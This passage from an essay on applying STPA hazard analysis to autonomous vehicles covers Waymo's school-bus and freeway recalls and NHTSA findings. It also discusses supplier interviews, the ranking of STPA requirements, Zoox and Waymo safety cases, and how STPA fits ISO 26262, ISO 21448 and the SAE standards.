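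*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes Waymo's explanation from a recall filing. The company had designed its software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A taxi waiting behind or beside a school bus could determine that it was in the way, and it then "reasoned that it should proceed in order to cease impeding the other vehicle". The taxis received 12 citations in less than two months.

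The invented taxi at the kerb faced the same conflict between staying put and making way. An STPA team might, for example, have written the unsafe control action "the software gives the proceed command while a school bus has its stop arm out". Whether they found it would depend on how they defined their variables. Other vehicles need to make way for an ambulance with its lights flashing but stay put for a school bus with its lights flashing. If the team had used one value, "priority vehicle", for both, their table would not have shown the conflict.

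Waymo said it had completed the software remedy in November 2025. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, at least five of them after Waymo had told the district about a fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the remedy had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after the remedy. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, as The Straits Times reported in *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Nobody has yet explained publicly why the taxis kept passing buses. The NTSB is investigating one such case, from Austin on 12 January 2026, and its *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* page (2026) listed the investigation as ongoing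 in April.

Roadworks caused a similar problem. From early April 2026, Waymo taxis in California and Arizona drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into lanes where people were working, according to Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026). The company restricted freeway driving in May and recalled 3,871 vehicles in June. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) counts 13 incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. In November, California barred Waymo from its freeways after repeated entries of this kind, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide. It then issued another recall because its taxis might enter a closed lane and keep driving. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo was still working on the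 remedy on 20 November and said none of these events had involved a collision or an injury.

Waymo filed another recall at the same time because of a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The taxi had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The published account does not describe what the taxi did next. An analyst applying STPA to any such design would ask how long the taxi should treat a hand signal as valid once it can no longer see the person who gave it. The invented taxi's remote assistant has the same problem with delayed video.

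In a letter to developers on 8 July 2026, NHTSA wrote that it had found "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. According to a law firm's summary published by Mondaq (2026), the agency had documented vehicles driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. The letter named no company and set no performance standard, though a bill in Congress and plans for federal standards followed.

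NHTSA called the problem a "functional insufficiency", a term from SOTIF. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, described the practical difficulty in an interview with Stillman for *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*. He said that crews arriving at an emergency don't bring extra people to drive vehicles away.

Emergency services wrote their procedures assuming that every vehicle has a driver who can hear a shout. A control structure makes that assumption visible. An analyst who draws the fire officer as a controller also has to draw an arrow from the officer to the taxi, and someone has to say what the arrow represents. It might be a hand signal that the cameras interpret, a telephone number, or a way to steer the taxi by hand. If the designers can't say, they have found a gap before it delays a fire engine.

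That only helps with the procedures that somebody remembers to include. School buses, ramp closures, flares and officers who step out of view each need their own variable, as the motorcycle between two lanes did in the analysis of Cruising Chauffeur. Bus drivers, road crews and firefighters would be useful members of an STPA team because they know which instructions other people on the road obey without thinking.

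### When a failure analysis or a crash rate is more use

Almost any accident can count as a failure of control, because STAMP treats a broken part as one way of losing control, so fitting an accident to this description is poor evidence for the theory. A better test is whether the analysis leads to a remedy that a simpler account would miss.

The company's preferred account of the Cruise taxi accident blames the other driver entirely and so gives no reason to change the taxi. Control analysis identifies two problems that each suggest a design change: the taxi wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the remote staff were not used. In the school bus cases, it also points to a remedy, which lies in how two sensible rules interact. The approach is strongest in cases like these, where working controllers interact badly, a controller's model of the situation is wrong, or the person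 with the right information has no authority to use it. It is also strong at identifying weak oversight, although ordinary investigators have been good at finding that too.

For a burst brake hose, FMEA is enough and takes much less work than CAST, though CAST would help an analyst who wanted to know why the maintenance system had missed the wear. The 737 MAX needed both, FMEA for the sensor and CAST for the assumptions about pilots.

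Neither kind can establish whether a fleet of vehicles is safer than human drivers. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo taxi hit a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo says that the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, that the taxi braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child considerably harder. The NTSB and NHTSA both opened investigations. An analyst using STPA could ask whether the taxi should have been going slower beside a hidden area outside a school, as in the earlier example of the invented taxi and the parked van. Finding out whether such taxis hit fewer children than human drivers do requires statistics.

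Waymo claims 80% fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers and 92% fewer that involve pedestrians. Such claims depend on a fair comparison. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, 2025) uses police-reported crashes and mileage to calculate human crash rates for several urban areas, separating freeways from surface streets. Waymo employees wrote the paper, but their data are public, so others can check the calculations.

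Fatal crashes are too rare to show quickly whether an autonomous fleet is safer than human drivers. If human drivers are involved in one fatal crash per 100 million miles, an equally dangerous fleet would have about a 5% chance of driving 300 million miles without one (*e*⁻³ ≈ 0.05). A fleet therefore needs to drive roughly 300 million miles without a fatal crash before anyone can claim with 95% confidence that it is safer.

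Crash rates also leave out hazards that have not yet caused a collision. Waymo reported no collisions from the incidents involving school buses described in its recall, or from those involving closed freeway lanes. Those events do not raise a crash rate, so Waymo's safety figures could all be correct while its taxis were driving past children. Exposing that hazard before it hurt someone required records of individual events and an analysis of why the taxis behaved as they did.

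The four cases also don't show how common such accidents are. Safety researchers write about them because they are striking examples of machines that worked as designed and still did harm. To estimate what share of accidents are of this kind, researchers would have to take every serious incident in a fleet over some period, including the unremarkable ones, and have several analysts classify each independently. The analysts would probably disagree quite often using the classification here, since one could attribute a crash to a supervision failure and another could attribute it to a false belief.

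## What engineers report when they use the method

Unlike researchers analysing a driverless car on paper, engineers at a carmaker usually can't draw the whole design, because the company buys cameras, radars and much of its software from suppliers, who protect their designs as trade secrets. The suppliers learn little about the rest of the car. Nouri, Berger and Törner (2023), in *On STPA for Distributed Development of Safe Autonomous Driving*, asked safety specialists how this missing information affects the use of STPA.

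### Fourteen safety experts

Two of the three researchers worked at Volvo Cars and the third at the University of Gothenburg. They interviewed 14 people from Swedish industry between January and March 2023, for one to two hours each. The interviewees all had at least five years' experience in safety, and the average was 12.

The interviewer played recorded explanations so that everyone heard the same thing, then asked multiple-choice questions followed by open ones. The researchers counted an answer only if the person clearly agreed with one option and then confirmed it. But the first three questions were about difficulties the researchers already had in mind, so the counts show how many experts agreed that those difficulties exist, not what they would have complained about unprompted.

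The study names five difficulties. Two rest on the literature alone: STPA's terms don't match those of the automotive standards, and STPA has no systematic way to link a carmaker's analysis to a supplier's. The other three are that STPA lacks a modular structure, that suppliers can't identify hazards, and that they can't model the whole function. The interviews support these:

| What the experts confirmed | Number out of 14 |
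|---|---|
| Carmakers and suppliers do not share full technical details | 12 |
| A supplier does not receive the definition of the whole vehicle function | 12 |
| A supplier sees only information relevant to its own part | 11 |
| A supplier's analysis should cover only its own part | 11 |
| Suppliers usually lack the full list of driving scenarios | 8 |

### A scenario split between two companies

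In the invented taxi's first loss scenario, a parked van hides a child, and the driving software takes an empty object list to mean the path is clear. Suppose a carmaker writes the driving software and a supplier writes the perception software. The carmaker's engineers find the unsafe control action, but to explain it they need to know what the perception software sends when something blocks its view. The supplier hasn't told them, so they write "perception software sends a wrong object list" and end the analysis there.

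The supplier's engineers know that the list is empty when the sensors can't see, but they don't know how the driving software interprets an empty list. Each company knows only half of the loss scenario and has no reason to think that its half is dangerous.

Under standard STPA, the supplier would have to model the rest of the car. Nouri and colleagues give the example of a camera system with eight elements in its control structure, two of them made by the supplier. They conclude that analysing all eight takes about four times the effort and cost, but this figure is just the ratio of eight to two, not a measurement of working hours. Their stronger objection is that the supplier would have to guess how the other six elements work, and wrong guesses could make the analysis wrong.

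A proposed variant called Sub-STPA divides the analysis between the carmaker and its suppliers. The carmaker analyses the whole vehicle, treats each purchased system as a closed box, and derives safety requirements for it. The supplier starts from those requirements instead of from losses and hazards. It draws only its own elements, represents everything outside them as a source of inputs and a receiver of outputs, and then looks for unsafe control actions and their causes as usual. Engineers can repeat this for the supplier's own suppliers and can trace each requirement back to a loss.

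The researchers described both versions without naming them, and 11 of the 14 experts recommended Sub-STPA for a supplier of this kind. If the experts had chosen at random, a result at least this favourable would occur about 3% of the time. But just before choosing, they had been asked whether suppliers can see the rest of the car, which only one of the two methods requires. Sub-STPA was also new, so they judged it from an explanation and a hypothetical example.

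Sub-STPA might or might not catch the empty list. If the carmaker's requirement is "report every person in the path", the supplier may ask why its software would fail to report someone, and think of the van. But reporting hidden areas helps only if the carmaker changes the driving software to use that information. The supplier therefore has to send its findings to the carmaker, just as the carmaker sends requirements to the supplier. The two companies could do this without exchanging source code by jointly reviewing what each message means, including an empty or old one, and what the receiving software does with it.

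Interviews are good evidence of obstacles like these, since safety engineers know which documents their suppliers won't send. They can also show whether engineers value a method, but not that it reduces accidents, because engineers see only the flaws that an analysis found and can't know which flaws would have led to a crash.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) describes a pilot study at Google that comes a little closer to measuring a benefit, though it concerned the reliability of an online service. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and an analysis done at the outset "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents", although this judgement was made in hindsight. The study also gives a rare figure for how much work an STPA takes.

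### Ranking 317 unsafe control actions

Besides finding problems, engineers must manage the requirements that STPA produces. In *A Scalable Framework for the Management of STPA Requirements*, Chen, El Badaoui and colleagues (2025) write that STPA of a complex system, such as helicopter operations, can produce "up to a few thousand requirements". They cite no analysis for this figure, but their own electric-aircraft study makes it plausible. They derived 432 requirements from the 110 highest-priority unsafe control actions, or about four each. At that rate, all 317 unsafe control actions would have produced about 1,250 requirements.

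El Badaoui and colleagues chose those 110 as follows:

1. Stakeholders, including the regulator and the air traffic service, rank 20 degrees of loss from 20 (everyone dies) down to 1 (a flight goes slightly less well than planned). Each unsafe control action gets the score of its worst loss.
2. The analysts score the controller by its position in the diagram. In the published example the regulator, at the top, scores 6 and the pilot scores 1.
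3. They multiply the two scores.
4. Separately, experts score the action from 1 to 3 for disruption, criticality, difficulty of detection and effect on other organisations, and 0 or 1 for likelihood. The analysts rescale each score to run from 0 to 1 and add them up.
5. A computer randomly changes the experts' scores by up to 10%, ranks the actions again, and repeats this 1,000 times. An action's expert score is its average rank plus the standard deviation, so a low score means that it is urgent.
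6. The analysts place each action on a five-by-five grid, with the product from step 3 on one axis and the expert score on the other.

Five of the published examples show how this works:

| Unsafe control action | Severity × controller | Expert score |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator announces an airspace restriction too late | 20 × 6 = 120 | 59 |
| Air traffic control clears a flight into conflict with other traffic | 20 × 5 = 100 | 30 |
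| Regulator certifies an aircraft too late for its scheduled flight | 12 × 6 = 72 | 209 |
| Regulator approves a scheduled flight too late | 4 × 6 = 24 | 209 |
| Pilot requests a landing too late, near a busy airfield in poor visibility | 20 × 1 = 20 | 59 |

The first measure ranks a late approval that disrupts a flight above a pilot's mistake that could kill everyone on board. El Badaoui and colleagues correctly argue that a regulator's mistakes can affect many operators at once, but they acknowledge that giving all of a controller's commands the same score may misrepresent some of them. The expert scores partly correct this ranking.

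They also claim that the random changes make the ranking more objective. The changes do show which actions would swap places if the scores were slightly different, but they do much less to address real disagreement, such as when two experts ranked a pair of the published examples in opposite orders. On a scale from 1 to 3, moving one level up or down changes the score by at least a third, well beyond the 10% that the computer tests. The random changes also leave a likelihood of 0 unchanged, because 10% of zero is zero.

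### From unsafe actions to a list of work

Chen and colleagues then rank the requirements. Each gets a weighted score:

*score = 0.4 × type + 0.3 × regulatory gap + 0.15 × time + 0.15 × cost*

A requirement scores highest for type if it removes the cause through a different design, and lowest if it relies on training or procedures. It also scores higher if existing regulations don't cover it, and if it is quick and cheap to carry out. Suppose each factor runs from 0 to 1 before weighting, with the five types evenly spaced. A slow, expensive redesign that removes a cause not covered by regulation scores 0.4 for type and 0.3 for the regulatory gap, a total of 0.7. A quick, cheap warning light for the same cause also totals 0.7, with 0.1 for the second-lowest type, 0.3 for the regulatory gap, and 0.15 each for speed and cost. These scores may help a manager plan next month's work, but the redesign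 and the warning light are not equally safe.

The computer again varies the scores, and the analysts combine the result with the priority of the unsafe control action. They also merge duplicate requirements, which reduced the total from 432 to 202. For example, three of the regulator's decisions were late because documents never arrived, so one requirement covers all three by making the landing site confirm that the regulator has received the documents. The merged requirement keeps its links to all three unsafe control actions.

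That requirement ended up in the top priority band for one of the three actions. Another published example, in which air traffic control clears a waiting aircraft too late, when its battery is nearly empty, ended up in the bottom band. The first framework's grid had put this action in the highest band for severity and controller and in the middle band for expert judgement, but its priority in the second framework is 0.00. The published figures fit a formula that multiplies the severity-and-controller product by (100 − expert score)/100 and sets negative results to zero. Here the product was 140 and the expert score 163, so the formula gives a negative result, which becomes zero despite the high severity.

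There are reasons for the difference. An aircraft flying in an unapproved slot could also be dangerous, and the experts judged that existing rules already covered the battery example's requirement, a limit on delays in the communication link. Even so, a scoring rule should not reduce the priority of an aircraft running out of power to zero. One remedy would be to keep every action that could kill someone above a minimum priority, whatever its other scores.

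### Likelihood comes back

STPA leaves out likelihood, but this way of ranking its results brings it back. El Badaoui and colleagues say that their likelihood criterion is not a probability based on historical data, which hardly exists for electric aircraft, but they describe the finished grid as showing severity against likelihood. An action scores 1 if existing regulations don't deal with it and it is likely to occur, and 0 if they do and it is unlikely. This combines two separate questions, because an action can be likely even when a rule forbids it. Uber had a rule against operators using phones, and its managers still caught 18 of them doing so.

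The experts' judgement is harder because they estimate how likely an unsafe control action is before anyone has written the loss scenarios that describe how it could happen.

Still, a team with 1,250 requirements can't address them all at once, and treating them as equally urgent is also a judgement about likelihood, probably a worse one. Ranking is reasonable if it is used only to decide what to do first. El Badaoui and colleagues say they don't intend to discard anything, but the project did not develop loss scenarios for the other 207 unsafe control actions at this stage. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which commissioned the work, plans to follow up the lower-priority findings with industry, according to its *STPA-based Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations*.

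### Keeping the analysis up to date

A car's software may change many times after the car goes on sale, and an update can make an assumption in the hazard analysis false. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) requires that an automated vehicle's safety argument never be invalid while the vehicle is in service, and treats data from the road as the main source of corrections. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) adds an analysis of what each update affects and applies its approach to an end-to-end driving system from the British company Wayve.

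To work out the effects of a change, engineers rely on the links between hazards, requirements and tests, which *Safety Practice and its Practitioners* (2018) describes as crucial for this task. Nouri and colleagues propose Sub-STPA partly because, when all the companies share one detailed diagram, each has to check every change for effects on its own part. With separate levels, a supplier that changes its software can first check whether the new version still meets the carmaker's requirements.

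Links are less useful for a trained network. If a supplier retrains the taxi's perception network, the network's response to almost any input may change, so the links lead to nearly every scenario that involves perception. The engineers have to rerun a large set of tests. Links also lead only to existing entries, so they can't reveal a new hazard that the update has created.

Somebody also has to be in charge of maintaining the analysis. The CAA makes all the members of an industry safety group, along with the Warwick researchers, responsible for keeping its aircraft analysis "alive", so each may assume that another is doing it.

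### Tools and training

There is little published evidence about the support that practitioners want. The Volvo study did not cover this. *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022) examined the frustrations of practitioners and instructors more directly, but it drew on only eight half-hour interviews with people recruited through personal contacts and referrals.

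Researchers mostly infer what engineers need from their own projects. Chen and colleagues built software that calculates the rankings, merges duplicates and exports a spreadsheet with the links intact. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) proposes a language model for similar tasks. On training, *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) notes that practitioners have no "book" on applying STPA to systems that change their own behaviour while running. The paper says from experience that such guidance lowers the cost of an analysis and improves its quality, but it gives no measurements.

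### Developers who say they use STPA

Zoox, owned by Amazon, runs robotaxis with no human controls. It published its safety case framework in August 2026, the week it began charging passengers in Las Vegas. The United States has no federal performance standards for such vehicles, so developers largely decide for themselves when their vehicles are safe enough (Axios, *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe*, 2026).

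Zoox's framework, reprinted in CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026), lists STPA alongside FMEA, FTA and HARA, the hazard analysis that ISO 26262 requires. It is most specific about the remote staff who advise a taxi in difficulty but don't drive it. Zoox says it uses STPA and past experience to identify what could go wrong with the staff's tools and procedures, and that the resulting scenarios shape their screens, training and tests. This is a sensible use of the method, but the framework doesn't include a control structure, unsafe control action or loss scenario, or name a screen that Zoox changed as a result.

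Zoox updates its safety case before every safety-relevant release. The release has to meet targets for the estimated number of miles per collision, injury and death, and the estimate allows for errors by remote staff and faults in their tools. Zoox doesn't publish the error rates it uses for remote staff, and STPA cannot supply them. Zoox has to rely heavily on its analysis because it has driven only about three million miles, while Waymo passed 100 million miles over a year ago, according to The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026). Zoox recalled all its robotaxis three weeks before it published its safety framework.

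In a job advertisement for a *Senior/Staff Systems Engineer, System Safety*, Zoox asks the successful applicant to use STPA results to inform test scenarios. This suggests the company's statements are sincere, but it is weak evidence of what its engineers do.

Waymo's statements are less direct. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) calls STPA important for complex systems, but says the company built its own method for analysing its driving behaviour software. A Waymo post (2025) explains the 12 criteria the company uses to decide whether its system is ready. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy* (2025) reports that Waymo repeats the same analysis before safety-relevant software updates, but this doesn't establish that its engineers redo an STPA each time.

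Like Zoox's framework, Waymo's statements include no STPA result that an outsider could check, whereas Continental's engineers at least printed examples.

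## How the analysis fits vehicle safety standards

A developer that uses STPA usually also has to convince customers or assessors that it has followed the vehicle industry's safety standards. No main standard is known to make STPA compulsory:

| Document | Edition | Subject | Position of STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Second, 2018 | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | Permitted, alongside a HARA |
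| ISO 21448 | First, 2022 | SOTIF | Suggested in an appendix |
| UL 4600 | Third, 2023 | Safety cases for autonomous vehicles | Permitted; the developer chooses its methods |
| ISO/TS 5083 | First, 2025 | Design and testing of automated driving systems | No known requirement |
| SAE J3187 | Revised 2023 | How to carry out an STPA | Recommended practice |
| SAE J3307 | First, 2025 | What an STPA must include | Binding on those who adopt it |

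A third edition of ISO 26262 is in preparation. ISO has sent its members a draft of Part 6, on software, and the catalogue entry for *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* gives 14 October 2026 as the date for the same stage. The German standards body, DIN, is also working on Part 3, which contains the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). DIN's *Road vehicles* project page lists a new title for Part 3, "Product development at the item level" instead of "Concept phase", but the title doesn't show whether the HARA will change.

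ISO/TS 5083 is newer, and BSI's *Road vehicles. Safety for automated driving systems. Design, verification and validation* (2025) lists it as current from 31 May 2025. It is a technical specification, which ISO uses for subjects where practice is still developing. A developer could most naturally apply STPA under ISO/TS 5083 through the analyses it already does for ISO 21448.

SAE International has published two documents on STPA itself. *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Recommended Practices for Evaluations of Safety-Critical Systems* (J3187, 2023) explains how to apply the method in any industry, and SAE added a separate appendix on SOTIF in September 2023. *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (J3307, 2025) defines the terms, steps and documents a complete STPA must include. Companies may use it to meet the requirements of a contract or regulation.

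Mark Vernacchia, a former General Motors engineer, chairs the task force that wrote SAE J3187 and J3307. Vernacchia (2025) recalls in *Learnings from Creation of SAE J3307* that its members began J3187 in 2018 intending to write a standard, before they understood how SAE distinguishes standards from recommended practices. They came from carmakers, Waymo, Zoox, MIT and many other organisations, and 95% of them already practised STPA. They modelled J3307 on SAE's existing standard for FMEA, which helped when a committee member objected that J3307 should be only a recommended practice.

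*The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (Vernacchia, 2025) explains that J3307 requires analysts to document the results of every sub-step. A carmaker can therefore require J3307 in a supplier's contract, and an assessor can check whether each document exists. But a team could produce every document and still miss a hazard, such as a motorcycle riding between two lanes.

### One missed steering command

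In a HARA under ISO 26262, engineers grade each malfunction for severity, exposure and controllability, as the Continental team did. Severity goes up to S3, for life-threatening or fatal injuries. Exposure goes up to E4, for situations that make up more than a tenth of driving time. Controllability goes from C1, where at least 99% of drivers or other road users could avoid the harm, to C3, where fewer than 90% could.

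Adding the three numbers reproduces the standard's table of integrity levels. A total of ten gives ASIL D, nine gives C, eight gives B and seven gives A. Below seven, ordinary quality management is enough.

A proposal from the Chinese carmaker BYD, Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Research on functional safety design for passenger vehicles based on STPA*, includes a useful example. The hazard is that a car loses the ability to move sideways. The unsafe control action is that its driving software gives no steering command on a curve. The first two rows below are BYD's ratings, and the third shows what happens to either of them if nobody can take over:

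| Situation | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway curve by day, 90–120 km/h, concrete barrier at the roadside | 3 | 4 | 1 | B |
| City curve at night, 30–60 km/h, pedestrians at the roadside | 3 | 4 | 2 | C |
| Either curve, with nobody able to take over | 3 | 4 | 3 | D |

STPA identifies the hazard, the missing command and the possible reasons the command is missing. In BYD's analysis, those reasons include failed hardware in the controller, too little training data, a camera dazzled by low sun, and an ambiguous message that leads the driver to switch the system off by accident. STPA produces none of the numbers in the table, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge.

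The numbers also rest on assumptions that an analyst using STPA would question. A C1 rating on the highway means that almost every driver would notice the missing command and steer in time. On a curve with a radius of 800 metres, a car that goes straight on is a metre off course after 40 metres, or 1.3 seconds at 110 km/h. Some drivers using the automation will be looking elsewhere, and Becker and colleagues worried about such distracted drivers in their analysis of lane centring.

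### Controllability without a driver

Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues (2017), in *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle*, found that always choosing a controllability rating of C3, as engineers might when there is no driver, is roughly right for a vehicle with passengers, who can do very little. For an empty vehicle, controllability depends on the other people on the road.

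The unmanned vehicle protects roadworks on German motorways by following a maintenance truck along the hard shoulder at no more than 12 km/h. If it drifts into the right-hand lane, drivers approaching from behind have to avoid it. The first version of the HARA therefore assigned ASIL D to the goal of staying on the hard shoulder, which put strict demands on the sensors, software and steering.

The team then added a goal that the steering must never turn beyond a set limit. If something else fails, the vehicle now enters the lane more slowly, which gives other drivers longer to react. To take two illustrative angles, a vehicle travelling at 12 km/h is a metre into the lane 0.6 seconds after crossing the line at 30 degrees, but takes 3.4 seconds to get that far at 5 degrees. The ASIL D rating moved to the steering limit, and the goal of staying on the hard shoulder fell to ASIL B.

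Rating controllability without a driver therefore depends partly on the vehicle's design and partly on a guess about how other road users will react. Stolte and colleagues had counted some factors that affect exposure, such as how often vehicles make emergency stops on the hard shoulder, but their severity and controllability ratings came entirely from experts. SAE's guidance on such ratings helped little because it did not consider driving on the hard shoulder. Robotaxi developers would find these ratings harder still, because they would have to judge how well cyclists, children and lorry drivers avoid a car that behaves in an unfamiliar way.

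The project also shows that a HARA can expose a wrong process model. Its engineers realised that the vehicle could move into traffic if the display showed the wrong operating mode, so they made displaying the correct mode a separate safety goal, rated ASIL A. They found this by repeatedly discussing the design, and warned that relying on experts' knowledge alone could miss scenarios in vehicles with more functions.

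### BYD's analysis of a whole car

The Continental engineers had already used STPA with ISO 26262 to analyse the automated driving system, but Zhong and colleagues want to analyse the whole car. They sort its functions into five groups: forward motion, sideways motion, vertical motion, energy, and body accessories such as doors and wipers. Engineers draw one control structure per group, so front steering, rear steering, lane keeping and stability control all appear in the same diagram.

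After finding the unsafe control actions, engineers rate each one in several driving situations and keep the highest ASIL. They do this before looking for causes, so the rating carries over to every cause and requirement. The ratings also help them decide early which unsafe control actions to study in more depth. For harm to people, though not for other losses, this avoids the elaborate scoring that the electric-aircraft team needed.

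The best argument for the single diagram is that it helps reveal a conflict that separate analyses could easily miss. Stability control brakes individual wheels to keep a car from skidding, and this also turns the car. On a curve, it could work against the driving software's steering command. BYD's table wrongly lists this as a cause of the missing command, but here the software gives a safe command and another controller counteracts it. The resulting requirement is that the functions be defined well enough to avoid conflicts, which leaves engineers to decide which system should take priority.

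The inherited ASIL causes a different problem because it only determines how rigorously engineers must develop electronics and software to prevent faults. A camera dazzled by the sun has no fault, so stricter control of faults will not help it detect the road. Zhong and colleagues therefore add a column that shows whether the unsafe control action also needs SOTIF analysis. The answer is yes in all six of their published examples, even when the steering controller turns the wheels without any request, so the column doesn't help engineers divide the work.

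BYD reports that STPA found 67.7% more causal factors than FMEA in one case and 42.1% more than FTA in another. As with other counts of this kind, readers cannot check these figures, because BYD does not publish the lists of factors.

### A kerb covered by snow

ISO 21448 is a better match for STPA because it deals with vehicles that do harm while working as designed. It relies on the ideas of a functional insufficiency, which is a weakness in the vehicle's capabilities or specification, and a triggering condition, which is something in the surroundings that turns this weakness into dangerous behaviour. In the invented taxi example, the parked van is a triggering condition, and the insufficiency is a message format that represents a hidden path the same way as an empty one.

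Ahlbrecht, Salem and colleagues, in *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF*, worked out how the two vocabularies correspond. The team, from the German Aerospace Center and two universities, used a driverless people mover called U-Shift as its example. U-Shift is approaching a bus stop in Braunschweig:

| Term in ISO 21448 | Term in STPA | At the bus stop |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Loss, limited to injury | The vehicle hits and injures someone |
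| Hazard | Hazard | It is too close to a person |
| Scenario condition | Context of the unsafe control action | Someone is waiting at the stop |
| Hazardous behaviour | Unsafe control action of the whole vehicle | It leaves its lane and drives over the kerb |
| Triggering condition | One kind of causal factor | Snow covers the kerb |
| Functional insufficiency | Another kind of causal factor | Its designers did not allow for hidden kerbs |

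The fourth row corrects an example in the appendix of ISO 21448 that treats unsafe control actions and hazardous behaviour as the same thing. Ahlbrecht and colleagues point out that this is true only of commands to the vehicle as a whole. An STPA also covers commands between components, and an unsafe one need not be a movement visible from outside the vehicle.

Matching the terms was the easier half of the job. STPA has no systematic way to decide which road conditions to consider, a gap that also showed in the analysis of lane changes at Continental. The team added two steps before it:

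1. Engineers draw a graph of the intended behaviour. It connects things in the street, such as signs and pedestrians, to conclusions such as "someone is waiting at a valid stop", and then to the right manoeuvre, here to keep in lane and stop.
2. They apply guide words like those of HAZOP to each part of the graph. "Provided incorrectly", applied to the manoeuvre, gives a vehicle that leaves its lane. "Not provided", applied to "valid bus stop", gives one that stops where there is no valid stop, and a car behind might run into it.

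Engineers then translate the results into unsafe control actions and use STPA to look for causes. The team also changed this last stage to require at least one triggering condition and at least one functional insufficiency in every loss scenario.

This division of labour suggests that STPA and ISO 21448 overlap only in part. The team lists four relevant objectives from the standard, and in the combined approach STPA meets only one of them, which is to find the insufficiencies and triggering conditions. The graph meets the objective of specifying the system and its surroundings. A relative of HAZOP, one of the methods STPA was supposed to improve on, meets the other two, which are to identify hazards and to identify and evaluate the risks of hazardous behaviour.

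The required pair of causes makes each scenario more useful to someone who has to comply with ISO 21448, but it also filters out scenarios that don't have that form. The team did not try the approach on a large system, and its example left out misuse by passengers and other people. The team also says that nobody can guarantee a complete list of scenarios for a vehicle on open roads.

### The four scenario areas

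ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether the vehicle behaves dangerously in them:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

Developers try to make areas 2 and 3 small enough that the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers from the carmaker China FAW and the consultancy Omnex proposed using STPA for this. *Identifying Effective STPA Control Structures to Characterize SOTIF Areas 1,2,3, and 4* (Yang, Di and colleagues) analyses a Level 3 highway driving feature using a three-level control structure. A strategic controller decides where the trip goes and whether to abandon it. A tactical controller chooses manoeuvres, and an operational controller follows the resulting path.

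The main idea of Yang's team is to put the road and the other traffic inside the controlled process, and to treat scenarios as outcomes of how the vehicle and its surroundings affect each other. Teams often list scenarios first and then analyse each one, which leaves any scenario missing from the list in area 3. Yang's team argues that with their approach a complete analysis is "no longer theoretically impossible".

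That is true only relative to the model. If the model of the surroundings has no school buses, the analysis won't generate any scenarios that include one. STPA can make an unknown scenario known, moving it from area 3 to area 2, where engineers can work on it, but it cannot measure how much is left in area 3.

The published results do not test the idea either, because the paper covers only the second and third steps of STPA and postpones the analysis of the four areas. Several of its unsafe control actions, such as giving "too much or too little" control in "unplanned situations", are too general to assign to any area. Yang and colleagues identified 13 hazards and 24 control flows, but they counted flows only for the strategic and operational controllers and left out the tactical controller, which they call the most critical.

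### Whether design errors can have a probability

Developers who follow ISO 21448 are led to ask how much risk remains, which STPA does not address. People who want an answer argue that a company that puts a vehicle on the road accepts some chance that it will kill someone, whether or not anybody calculates that chance. An assessor who sees only a list of scenarios and remedies can't tell whether the chance is one in a thousand a year or one in a million.

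Leveson and others who share her view reply that such numbers have no sound basis for software and design errors. A brake hose has a failure rate because thousands of similar hoses have worn out under similar conditions. A design error is present in every copy from the first day and takes effect whenever the right conditions occur. Engineers should remove any such error they know about, and they have no data on the ones they don't. Managers may then leave a hazard alone because of a small, invented number.

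ISO 26262 treats hardware and software differently. For an ASIL D goal, engineers must aim for less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. They don't calculate such a rate for software, where a higher ASIL means stricter design, review and testing. VDA's *Technical risk analysis of software-based functionalities* (2025), a non-binding guide from the German car industry's association, advises against calculating probabilities in most fault trees for software, because reliable statistics usually don't exist. The association has no special attachment to STPA, so its agreement with Leveson on this point gives her view some independent support.

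The same guide lists the lack of a quantitative rating as one of STPA's limits and recommends adding an FMEA to get one. That would not answer the question about remaining risk, because an FMEA's risk priority number is a product of scores, not a probability. An ASIL doesn't answer it either, because its exposure rating measures how often a car is on a curve, and no part of the ASIL measures how often the software will fail to steer there.

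For a known scenario, however, developers can estimate something. Suppose that a fleet of people movers approaches bus stops a million times a year (all these figures are invented). Snow hides the kerb on 1 approach in 200. Tests show that the vehicle then drives over the kerb 1 time in 50, and someone is standing close to it 1 time in 4:

*1,000,000 × 1/200 × 1/50 × 1/4 = 25 dangerous events a year*

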